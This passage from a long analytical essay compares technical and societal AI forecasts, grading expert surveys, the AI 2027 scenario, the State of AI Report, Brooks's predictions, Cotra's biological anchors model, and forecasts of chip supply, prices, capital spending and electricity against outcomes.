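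His best example was the history essay. Experts expected AI to achieve this in 2023, and he judged that it did. But that forecast came from the respondents who named years. Grace and colleagues published a combined forecast of 2026.

Alexander was much more critical of the 2022 survey, which repeated the same milestones. By his count, AI met nine of them earlier than the experts expected and none later. The 2022 respondents expected AI to beat professional poker players in 2027, but it had already done so in 2019. They expected five more milestones to take between four and ten years, but ChatGPT met them about three months after the survey closed.

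He suggested that experts tend to predict the same wait whenever they are asked, so that a moderately hard task is always five to ten years away. The two surveys were six years apart, and the typical forecast date was three years later in the second. If he is right, the 2016 respondents were partly lucky, because five to ten years happened to be about right for many tasks then but was far too long in 2022.

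### Clear tests and tasks closer to real work

Alexander gave both a forecast year and the year AI succeeded for each of eleven of the 2016 milestones. Four of them have a clear score or a right answer. The other seven resemble work that people do, or need someone to judge the quality of the result.

| Milestone | Type | Forecast | Achieved | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win at top-level poker | Clear test | 2019 | 2019 | None |
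| Group pictures of unfamiliar objects | Clear test | 2020.5 | 2021 | 0.5 years too early |
| Sort very long lists of numbers | Clear test | 2021 | 2022 | 1 year too early |
| Answer simple factual questions | Clear test | 2021 | 2022 | 1 year too early |
| Write a high school history essay | Closer to work | 2023 | 2023 | None |
| Transcribe speech in noisy places | Closer to work | 2026 | 2022 | 4 years too late |
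| Answer open-ended factual questions | Closer to work | 2026 | 2022 | 4 years too late |
| Answer questions with no settled answer | Closer to work | 2026 | 2022 | 4 years too late |
| Explain a game-playing AI's moves | Closer to work | 2026 | 2022 | 4 years too late |
| Write simple, readable Python code | Closer to work | 2026 | 2021 | 5 years too late |
| Turn a video into a 3D model of the scene | Closer to work | 2026 | 2021 | 5 years too late |

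The average error was 0.6 years for the clear tests and 3.7 years for the rest. That seems to support the idea that precise questions are easier to forecast, but the table includes only milestones that AI had met by 2023. Three video-game milestones with clear scores were already two or three years overdue by then: StarCraft II, Angry Birds, and beating novices at half of a set of Atari games after 20 minutes of practice. Counting those delays as errors raises the average for clear tests to at least 1.5 years. Folding laundry and telephone banking were also overdue, and including them lowers the average for the rest to about 3.2 years.

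Much of the remaining gap may come from people giving round numbers when they have little idea. All six of the large errors were forecasts of 2026, ten years after the survey, and 15 of the 32 milestones had that forecast. The grades are also unreliable, since Alexander counted transcription and the 3D model as successes when he assessed the 2016 survey but not when he assessed the 2022 one.

All of these milestones are about what AI can do, so comparing the clear ones with the vague ones provides little evidence about forecasts of societal effects. The type of task seems to have mattered as much as how clearly the milestone was defined, since Levermore judged that AI had progressed faster than experts expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

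### Famous mathematics problems

Mathematics gives a much harder test of whether precise questions are easier to forecast. A proof is either right or wrong, and mathematicians agree on which open problems are famous. The best known are the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each.

AI researchers surveyed in 2016 and 2023 put mathematical research decades away. In 2016, respondents expected AI to need about 43 years, until around 2060, to routinely prove theorems worthy of the top journals, and 34 years to match the best students in the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition. In 2023, respondents expected it to need 22 years to prove publishable theorems and 27 years, until 2050, to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats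 humans at all tasks*. Grace and colleagues noted that the 2023 respondents expected AI to write a best-selling novel about 20 years before it could do either.

Todd reported that the median estimate for a problem of this kind in the December 2024 survey was about 2054, four years later than the 2023 forecast, although AI had become better at mathematics in between. The difference may be partly due to how the two figures were calculated.

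AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. By October, it had solved hundreds of other important open problems, and in November it helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize Problem, about how prime numbers are distributed. The median respondent in 2024 had expected the first such result to take about 29 years, but it took 21 months. That forecast was 28 years too late, while the largest error in the table above was five years.

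Other forecasters did only slightly better. The LEAP experts' median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would help substantially by 2040, which implies a 40% chance that even this easier milestone would take about 15 years or more. Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027, for a Brier score of 0.86. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and new mathematical insight. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament made a similar mistake about the Mathematical Olympiad.

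A few people expected this kind of progress. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted it in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

A researcher who gave 2054 as the median could still have given a few per cent to the next two years, and would have been surprised but not proved wrong. Even so, the precise question did not lead to an accurate forecast. Respondents had no trend to extend, because AI had solved no Millennium Prize Problems before 2026. On FrontierMath, where there was a trend, extending it would have been more accurate than the LEAP panel's median.

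### Every task or every occupation

The survey's broadest forecasts are about when machines will outperform people at everything. AI Impacts asks about this in two ways. Most respondents say when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A smaller group, chosen at random, says when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The years with a 50% chance have been very different:

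| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues called the gap between the two forecasts surprising and said they did not know its cause. They pointed out two differences between the questions. Only the task question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation question came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after respondents had named a job they thought would be among the last that machines could do. Someone who has just thought of one of the hardest jobs to automate is likely to choose a late date for all occupations.

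The gap also appears in the individual answers, so the averaging method did not create it. Adamczewski found that among 2023 respondents who gave years, the median time until a 50% chance was 20 years for tasks and 70 years for occupations. Among those who gave probabilities, the median was 50% for tasks within 40 years, but only 10% for occupations within 50 years.

The gap between the two forecasts may exist because the events really are different. A hospital may keep its surgeons long after a machine can operate, because of the law, patients' trust or the cost of new equipment. On this view, 2047 is a technical forecast, 2116 is closer to a societal one, and society needs the 69 years between them to adapt. Demirer and colleagues found that a large increase in code led to a much smaller increase in software releases, which makes some delay plausible.

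But both questions told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Respondents who followed these instructions were not forecasting when hospitals would replace surgeons. Any who ignored them gave answers that mix technical and societal forecasts in unknown proportions. The gap also shrank from 104 years in the 2022 survey to 69 in the 2023 survey, which is hard to explain if respondents had a considered view of how long society takes to adapt. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, wondered whether respondents really expected AI to do everything better than people and then go largely unused for generations.

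Neither date has arrived, so the gap can't show which forecast is more accurate, but it does show how much researchers' answers depend on the question. If the two questions describe the same event, at least one of the 2023 dates must be wrong by 34 years or more. Both questions are about what machines will be able to do, so the gap isn't evidence that technical forecasts are more reliable than societal ones.

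Adamczewski combined the two sets of answers and got a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. He also found that people report the task forecast far more often than the occupation forecast, so most readers see the task forecast of 2047 but not the occupation forecast of 2116 from the same survey.

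## Scenarios and yearly predictions graded afterwards

Some of the best-known AI forecasts come from people who published detailed predictions and checked them later. Most of these forecasters made claims about both technology and society, so readers can compare the two within one document. This comparison is less reliable than one based on a forecasting tournament, because the forecaster usually picks the topics, the wording and the grades.

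### AI 2027

The AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It follows a fictional leading company, OpenBrain, from the automation of coding to superintelligence. The project first graded the scenario in February 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gave each numerical prediction a pace, where 50% means that events moved half as fast as in the scenario. The overall pace was about 65%. In August 2026, the project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%.

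The table separates some of the technical claims from the societal ones.

| Claim | Type | Scenario | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | Technical | 85% | 74.5% |
| Lag of the best Chinese models, mid-2026 | Technical | 6 months | About 7 months |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | Societal | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | Societal | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
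| Leading company worth $500 billion | Societal | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| China merges its AI projects, mid-2026 | Societal | Yes | No sign of it |

Of the two technical forecasts in the table, the one for SWE-bench was less accurate. The best score was 72% when the scenario came out, so the project was forecasting a rise of 13 points. The actual rise was 2.5 points. In log-odds, the forecast rise was about six times the actual one.

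Revenue, by contrast, grew faster than forecast. In the scenario, the leading company's revenue slightly more than doubles between late 2025 and September 2026. The actual leader's revenue more than tripled, from OpenAI's $20 billion to the $65 billion that Todd gives for Anthropic. The size of the error depends partly on which company is compared with OpenBrain. The forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) cites nearly $50 billion for OpenAI at the end of September, excluding its partners' share of sales. The forecast was too low by a factor of 1.7 compared with Anthropic's revenue and 1.3 compared with OpenAI's.

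Critics had expected the opposite error, a revenue forecast that was too high. *Comments on "AI 2027"* called the scenario's figure of $140 billion for OpenAI in 2027 implausible, because OpenAI itself did not expect to pass $125 billion until 2029. By September 2026, Anthropic's revenue would have had to slightly more than double to reach $140 billion.

Predictions about politics and public opinion did worst. The project said its biggest error was its prediction of how prominent AI would be in the public's mind, because the poll it had chosen showed no increase. It questioned whether the poll was a good measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. Respondents to the AI Digest survey had made the same mistake about a similar poll.

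The mid-2026 part of the scenario, "China Wakes Up", gives the best support for the usual assumption that technical forecasts are more accurate. The project judged that the technical claims in this part roughly held, including the six-month lag and a Chinese share of about 12% of the world's AI computing power. The main political claim, that the Communist Party would bring China's AI projects together and make computing power a top priority, was apparently wrong. The project added that its staff are not experts on China.

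### Errors in the starting point

In the February grading, uplift in software research at the leading companies was also far behind the scenario, having moved at only 17% of its pace. In comments on the blog Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo explained that uplift had grown about as fast as he expected, but from a lower level. After the project wrote the scenario, METR published a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took longer on tasks when they could use AI. The project then lowered its estimate of uplift in early 2025, and its new estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its old one for early 2025.

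So the 17% mostly reflects an error about conditions when the forecast was made, like the outdated starting values in the AI Digest survey. It is also measured against a rough estimate, because nobody can observe uplift directly. The project's estimates for 2026 draw on sources as different as METR's measurements (1.04 to 1.2) and a survey of Anthropic's staff (an average of 4).

Even METR's task time horizon has two grades. Progress was 104% as fast as in a typical run of the project's forecasting model, but 66% as fast as on the graph the project first published, which contained an error. Someone could therefore cite the same measurement to show that AI was slightly ahead of the scenario or well behind it.

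### Numbers and descriptions

The project graded each numerical prediction by the pace of actual progress relative to the forecast, and gave each descriptive prediction a short verdict such as "seems correct" or "fairly accurate". Most descriptive predictions were judged to be on schedule, even though progress on the numerical ones was at 65% of the predicted pace.

The descriptions may have been better forecasts, but they were also easier to satisfy. In the scenario, AI agents for everyday tasks struggle to get widespread use in mid-2025, and coding agents begin to change programming. Both happened, but the scenario set no threshold for widespread use or for how much programming had to change. The project admitted that its account of how companies train models to follow a written specification was already true when it published.

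Descriptions that included a number did less well. The scenario put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and the project later estimated the real lead at zero to two months. A reader objected that the project hadn't named the leading company when it graded this prediction. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside assessment, concluded that events were only about a month behind the scenario, but noted that the claims for mid-2025 were the easiest to verify.

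The overall figure also depends on the project's own choices. The project got 65% by averaging categories, because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power and it didn't want one category to dominate. The individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. For the August grading, the project dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench miss, and the computing predictions for late 2025. Some of the rise from 65% to between 70% and 90% may therefore come from the change in which predictions were graded.

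Todd points out that the scenario was a *modal* forecast, meaning the single most likely course of events. The median date is usually later than the modal one, because delays can be very long but progress can only be so fast. The scenario has AI surpassing the best human programmers in March 2027, but the median of Eli Lifland, one of its writers, was 2030. He would therefore have expected a pace below 100%, so such a pace isn't evidence that he was too optimistic about technology.

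### The State of AI Report

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following year's edition grades them. Its scorecard (State of AI Report, 2026) covers 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48% if only full hits count and 57% if partials count as half.

The scorecard's breakdown by topic covers 57 of the 59 forecasts made from 2018 to 2024. The table below sorts its nine topic labels into three groups. Research covers topics mostly about what scientists and AI systems can do, industry covers companies, products and money, and politics covers governments.

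| Group | The scorecard's labels | Forecasts | Hits | Partials | Misses | Score with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Research, bio, safety | 22 | 13 | 2 | 7 | 64% |
| Industry | Industry, investment, media, hardware | 25 | 13 | 3 | 9 | 58% |
| Politics | Policy, geopolitics | 10 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 55% |

The order fits the idea that accuracy falls with distance from the technology, but it depends on how the forecasts are grouped. Hardware is grouped with industry because the hardware misses that the report describes were about business, such as mergers between chipmakers that never closed. If hardware is grouped with research instead, research falls to 58% and industry rises to 65%. The gaps are also small for so few forecasts. Research leads politics by 9 points, with a standard error of about 16.

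The labels are open to dispute. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) uses the label "policy" for a forecast that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a rule on purchases by AI agents, though those companies will decide whether to do so. It uses "industry" for a forecast that a regulator or stock exchange will blame AI agents for an abnormal share price.

The report concludes that it predicts technology and its builders better than governments and dealmakers, but its figures only partly support this. Forecasts about policy scored 67%, between those about industry at 75% and research at 63%. Investment and geopolitics were clearly the weakest areas, both at 38%, but each had only four forecasts.

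Many of the misses were right about the direction but too early. A political example is the report's 2018 prediction that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. The report graded this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of US export controls. A technical example is its 2023 prediction that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model, which was also a miss after a year but later came true.

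Of the ten forecasts from 2025, two were hits, five were partials and three were misses, the most partials of any year. One of the partials was a forecast that a backlash against data centres would affect the 2026 elections. Opposition to data centres did become a campaign issue, but the State of AI Report withheld full credit because the forecast also included an effect on the results. Another grader might have called this a miss, since the effect on the vote was the harder part to predict. The report grades its own forecasts and advises readers to treat partials with suspicion.

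None of the forecasts came with a probability, so they have no Brier score. A 48% hit rate would be poor if the events were likely and very good if each had a 10% chance. According to the report, most of its forecasts were about unlikely events, but nobody recorded how unlikely they seemed at the time.

### Brooks on robots and self-driving cars

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has founded several robot companies, published dated predictions about cars, robots and AI, and spaceflight on 1 January 2018 and promised to review them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) writes that they have held up well but were slightly too optimistic overall, although many readers in 2018 thought them very pessimistic.

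Brooks argues that research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and change across the economy all move at different speeds, and that people go wrong by assuming they move at the same speed. His list of 20 predictions about self-driving cars, which senior executives made around 2017, illustrates this. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none came true.

Most of Brooks's own predictions have the form "no earlier than" a given year. Such a prediction fails only if the event happens sooner, so the form favors pessimists, and a prediction can be correct even if the event happens long after the stated year. Brooks predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of US car sales no earlier than 2027. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5%, so the prediction is correct, though Brooks himself said it was probably "wildly optimistic".

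In mid-2026, Rodney Brooks judged seven of his predictions before their deadlines in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026). One was that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. Waymo, Google's self-driving taxi company, had service in five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have to grow fivefold in 2027 for the prediction to be wrong.

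Brooks predicted that a driverless taxi service that picks people up and drops them off anywhere within part of a major city would come no earlier than 2032. At the start of 2025, he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. But he put the prediction in a category he calls "hemming and hawing" instead of marking it wrong, because Waymo's staff can give a stuck car instructions remotely, and gig workers do jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

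Brooks's prediction still stands as a technical claim about when a car can handle every situation alone, but it was about eight years too pessimistic as a societal claim about when passengers can hail a car with no driver. For his 50-city prediction, Brooks relaxed the rule and accepted taxis with remote help, but that prediction was safe under either definition.

Brooks's best-known success in AI was a deliberately unspecific prediction that a generally accepted "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. Large language models took that role in 2023. Brooks says he was lucky with the date and had no idea what the new thing would be. A sceptic could also question whether language models go beyond deep learning, since they are a form of it.

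### Carlini's reader survey

In November 2024, the computer scientist Carlini (2024) invited readers of *You should forecast the future of AI* to make 30 forecasts for 2027 and 2030, on topics ranging from the price of using a language model to unemployment and damage from AI disasters. For quantities, Carlini asked for a 90% interval.

Although the final results are not in, Carlini (2025) found that at most half of the readers' intervals for one question can contain the result, because the intervals were so narrow and so far apart. The question asked what percentage of participants the best AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest, so an interval of 0 to 100 was certain to contain the result.

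Carlini reported the same overconfidence across all the questions, technical and societal. Some readers were 90% confident that the most valuable AI company would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion. Many gave intervals for unemployment that left out 4%, which is close to normal, so they were almost certain of a large rise. On the price of language models, a technical question, Carlini thought readers expected far too little progress. DeepSeek's V3 model already cost about $1 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process), and he expected anyone whose interval left out $1 would probably be wrong.

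These readers did much worse than the people in the AI Digest survey, whose 80% intervals contained the benchmark results 81% of the time. AI Digest asked about the end of the following year and showed respondents the current value of each quantity, while Carlini asked about dates two to five years ahead. Technical subject matter doesn't fully explain the difference in accuracy, since the programming contest was technical too.

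### Whether AI writes 90% of code

In March 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) marks this as missed. *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (Intelligibberish, 2026) also grades it a failure, "with asterisks" for Anthropic's claims about its own code. It cites Google, where AI wrote over 30% of new code, and Microsoft, where the share was 20% to 30%.

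The prediction was clearly wrong for the software industry as a whole, but about right for Anthropic, except in its timing. The company stated in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions that September, a year after the latest date Amodei had given.

The verdict also depends on whether we count lines of code or software releases. Demirer and colleagues found that developers who adopted interactive agents changed 8.4 times as many lines as before. If they still wrote as much by hand as they used to, AI wrote 88% of their lines (1 − 1 ÷ 8.4), so the tools they already had brought them close to Amodei's figure. But they released only 1.2 times as many pieces of software, and by the same calculation AI accounts for just 17% of releases.

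Amodei's sentence combines a technical claim, that AI can write most code, with a societal one, that programmers will let it. Google's programmers could use models about as capable as Anthropic's, so the gap between the two companies is mostly a difference in adoption. His forecast was therefore much less accurate about adoption across companies than about what the best tools could do.

### Which forecasts people remember

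Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, *What 2026 Looks Like*, has had several favourable reviews. Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with him about the future of AI, praised its predictions about technology but not those about society. Alexander, who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, called the essay a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Kokotajlo has since conceded one of the errors about society, writing that AI propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared".

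These reviewers judged the essay as a whole, so there are no separate hit rates for its technical and societal claims. The essay is also famous partly because it turned out well. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after he published it, and his later work drew attention back to it. If 100 people had written such essays and each had a 5% chance of looking prescient by luck, about five would, and readers would hear mostly about those five.

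AI Forecast Ledger selects in the opposite direction, recording the "loudest" public predictions, which tend to be extreme. Only one of the five it has settled came true, a narrow technical prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses were Amodei's claim about code, a claim about radiologists, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's claim that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. According to Intelligibberish, Musk repeated his claim in January 2026 but postponed the date by a year. Three of the four misses were about work, which fits the view that societal forecasts are harder, but the ledger chose these claims because they were bold.

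Forecasters' own lists also leave things out. On the last day of 2017, when a bitcoin cost more than $12,000, Brooks nearly predicted when it would fall to $200. He decided against it because he had no expertise in the subject, which kept a probable failure off his record. His scorecard also omits what surprised him most, the growth in launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket from 46 to 582 in eight years, because he had made no prediction about it.

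## Forecasts of computing power, cost, investment and electricity

Chips, data centres and power stations should be the easiest part of AI to forecast, because factories take years to build, companies announce spending plans in advance, and hardware has improved at a fairly steady rate for decades. Forecasters who extended long-run hardware trends have done reasonably well, but they have done much worse at predicting how much companies would spend and how efficiently they would use what they bought.

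### The biological anchors model

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a forecast of when someone would be able to afford the computing power to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Alexander describes the method in *Biological Anchors*, on Astral Codex Ten. Cotra first estimated how many arithmetic operations (FLOP) it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of the time, had needed about 10²³. Nobody knew the figure for transformative AI, so Cotra based estimates on biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain does in a lifetime or all animal brains did during evolution, and took a weighted average of them.

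Cotra then forecast how quickly developers would close the distance:

effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how much developers get from each FLOP, and it rises as researchers find better training methods. If it doubles, developers need half as much computing for the same result. Hadshar reported that Cotra moved her median date from 2050 to 2040 in August 2022.

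The date can't be graded yet, but the inputs can.

| Input | Cotra's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $80 million by the end of 2021, $1 billion in 2025 | About $50 million for GPT-4 in 2022, about $400 million for GPT-4.5, released in 2025 |
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2025 | About 4.2 × 10¹⁸ by 2023 |
| Algorithmic progress | 30% a year | 200% a year |
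| Effective compute | 3.6-fold a year | 10.7-fold a year |

The spending forecast was too high, though probably by less than the table suggests. Cotra meant to include models that companies trained but never released, which she thought might be two to eight times bigger than the published ones. The hardware forecast was already too pessimistic by a factor of ten two years before its target date. This may be partly because she assumed that chips run at about a third of their top speed. Cotra had warned that her hardware price estimates were the most likely of her estimates to be "knowably mistaken".

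Neither error mattered much, because at the growth rate Cotra expected, a one-off tenfold error in the price of computing moves the final date by less than two years (ln 10 ÷ ln 3.6 = 1.8). An error in a growth rate matters much more because it compounds. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander concluded that Cotra's estimates of growth in spending and in FLOP per dollar were close, and that the forecast went wrong because of her estimate of algorithmic progress.

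It is possible to work out roughly how much. Dividing 3.6 by 1.3 shows that Cotra expected physical computing to grow about 2.8-fold a year. The actual figure was 3.6-fold, partly because companies also made their training runs longer, which her model left out. Alexander described the distance from 2020 to AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion. Here is how long it would take to cross at constant growth:

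| Growth rates | Effective compute per year | Years to grow a trillionfold |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 3.6-fold | 21.6 |
| Cotra's, with the actual algorithmic progress | 8.3-fold | 13.1 |
| Actual | 10.7-fold | 11.7 |

Correcting that one parameter removes nearly nine years of the ten-year difference. The real model gave later dates than this sketch because it assumed that spending would eventually slow down.

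Cotra had taken the rate of algorithmic progress mainly from one paper. Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 and found that the computing needed to match the 2012 model halved every 16 months, which is progress of 68% a year. Cotra lowered this to 30%, reasoning that researchers make faster progress on a narrow, well-defined benchmark than they would on something as broad as transformative AI. This is similar to the usual argument that narrow quantities are easier to forecast. The adjustment made the estimate less accurate, but most of the error came from the data. On a log scale, the cut from 68% to 30% accounts for about a third of the miss, and the gap between 68% and 200% accounts for the rest.

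Later research found that algorithmic progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks, where there is plenty of room to improve, than on easy ones. Matching a 2012 image classifier was an easy task by 2019. Cotra did say she had spent less time on this parameter than on any other main component of the model, and the blogger Nostalgebraist soon pointed out that a complicated model might depend on one or two such guesses.

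### How far one parameter explains the date

In 2023, Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to include AI speeding up its own development, and got a median of 2043. According to Alexander, the date became 2030 when John Crox put Epoch AI's measured growth rates into Davidson's version. But the growth rates alone moved the date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change came from Crox's estimate that AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which implied that full automation needed much less computing than Davidson had thought. That estimate is a judgement and is far harder to check than a growth rate.

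Kokotajlo has long argued that Cotra's model depends mainly on its computing requirement. When he kept all her other inputs and substituted a requirement he found reasonable, he also got a median of about 2030. Correcting a growth rate and correcting a guess about brains therefore lead to the same date, so we can't tell from the date which correction was right.

A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure had largely determined the answer in advance. If Cotra had started with faster algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else to keep the date respectable. The reader noted that her 2022 update gave about five reasons for an earlier date, none of them simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. Alexander replied that Cotra had little freedom to choose, because hardly any other study of algorithmic progress existed in 2020, and that even rounding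 up the study's figure would have given a date that was much too late. The arithmetic supports his second point, since algorithmic progress of 68% a year gives effective compute growth of only 4.7-fold.

The forecasters in the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity were less accurate than Cotra, although they had two more years of evidence. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' figures for spending, hardware prices and efficiency into Cotra's model, it gave a 35% probability of affordable transformative AI by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Cotra's own figures gave 46% by 2050.

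The model's uncertainty range was also too narrow. It assigned less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those forecasters commonly gave by early 2026. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had objected that it treated quantities such as algorithmic progress as single numbers rather than ranges.

### The supply of chips

Forecasts of chip supply are less ambitious, and extending simple trends has worked better for them. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 sharply increased demand for Nvidia's H100 chip, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. But extending the 2023 rate for two years would have predicted 36-fold growth, nearly six times the actual growth of about 6.3-fold.

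Extrapolating from a longer period would have given a more accurate forecast. Epoch AI estimated that the total computing power of Nvidia's installed chips had grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019. This rate is roughly comparable to growth in sales, because when sales grow at a steady rate, the installed total eventually grows at the same rate. Two years at that pace gives 5.3-fold growth, 15% below the actual growth in sales.

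Even a trend that included the surge gave a fairly accurate forecast. Luke Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimated that the computing capacity of chips from all major designers had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, later put the latest year's growth at 2.6-fold. Extending the earlier rate over that year would have overestimated capacity by 27%, with forecast growth 1.25 times actual growth on a log scale. Extending METR's older trend in task time horizons missed by far more.

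It isn't clear whether chip sales are still slowing. Epoch AI found some evidence of a slowdown, but it was not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had booked no sales of its new Rubin chips when its quarter ended in July 2026.

Chip supply also only partly predicts what the chips can do. Li found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year that raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Someone who forecast raw capacity perfectly and assumed agent capacity would grow at the same rate would have underestimated agent capacity by a factor of 1.8. As with Cotra's model, efficiency was harder to predict than hardware.

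### The price of a given performance

Efficiency has the most direct effect on prices. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score at different dates on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The cost fell 13-fold a year, and faster for mathematics (16- to 19-fold) than for games (7- to 10-fold). They cautioned against reading the numbers as exact, since benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what customers pay.

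Few people published dated forecasts of the cost of using a given level of AI, and the best-known one is a rule of thumb. In *Three Observations*, an essay from February 2025, Sam Altman wrote that this cost falls about tenfold every 12 months. The average fall was 13-fold, which gives his forecast a share of 0.90 and would make it one of the most accurate forecasts of AI. This somewhat overstates his accuracy because the average includes years before he wrote, so he was partly describing the past.

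Altman's rule can greatly underestimate how fast the cost of a single level of performance falls. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop. The rule gives a drop of about 32-fold in 18 months.

Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a given score falls 75-fold a year when AI has just reached it, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggested that companies briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition drives the price down. A forecaster who extended the initial rate for two years would predict a drop of about 5,600-fold. If the rate instead slowed steadily to 4.7-fold, the drop would be about 350-fold, so the forecast would be 16 times too high.

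In an earlier estimate, from 2025, Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and score. It warned that the fastest declines were recent and might not last. The warning was sensible, since the middle of that range on a log scale, 90-fold, is about seven times the later average. Still, a range that wide is of little use to a business budgeting for next year.

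These prices also depend on business decisions. Nils Lehr, an economist commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that AI companies make large losses, so prices may be falling partly because investors subsidise users. If the subsidies ended, prices could rise while the technology kept improving.

### Capital spending

Financial analysts have consistently underestimated large technology firms' spending on AI, despite having access to the firms' accounts and their executives' guidance. Goldman Sachs (2025) reported in *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* that at the start of both 2024 and 2025, the analysts' consensus implied that capital spending would grow by about 20% that year. It grew by more than 50% both times. On a log scale, analysts predicted at most 45% of the change.

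Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). In December 2025, Goldman Sachs put analysts' consensus forecast for 2026 at $527 billion for those four companies and Oracle. By October 2026, the four alone planned to spend up to $740 billion, Fortune reported. If they spend it all, analysts will have predicted at most 43% of the increase, measured on a logarithmic scale, because their forecast included Oracle. Assuming another year of 50% growth would have given a forecast of $615 billion, or 69% of the increase on the same scale.

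It would be risky for analysts to treat their three underestimates in a row as a bias and raise their forecasts to correct it. Another year of 80% growth would take the four firms' capital spending to about $1.3 trillion, more than 4% of US output. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* included a projection that capital spending by the same four firms and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell assets or run down savings. Epoch AI has also estimated worldwide AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year, and argued that a faster build-out would require dramatic changes in the economy. Growth will eventually slow, but the trend doesn't show in which year.

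### Electricity

Forecasts of data centres' electricity use have a longer history, and for many years they were too high rather than too low. In 2007, the US Environmental Protection Agency told Congress that American data centres had used 61 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh) in 2006 and could use more than 100 billion by 2011 if efficiency kept improving at its current pace. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi and colleagues, 2016) estimated that they used 70 billion kWh in 2014, only 4% more than in 2010. That puts use in 2011 at roughly 68 billion kWh, so the agency's projection was almost 50% too high.

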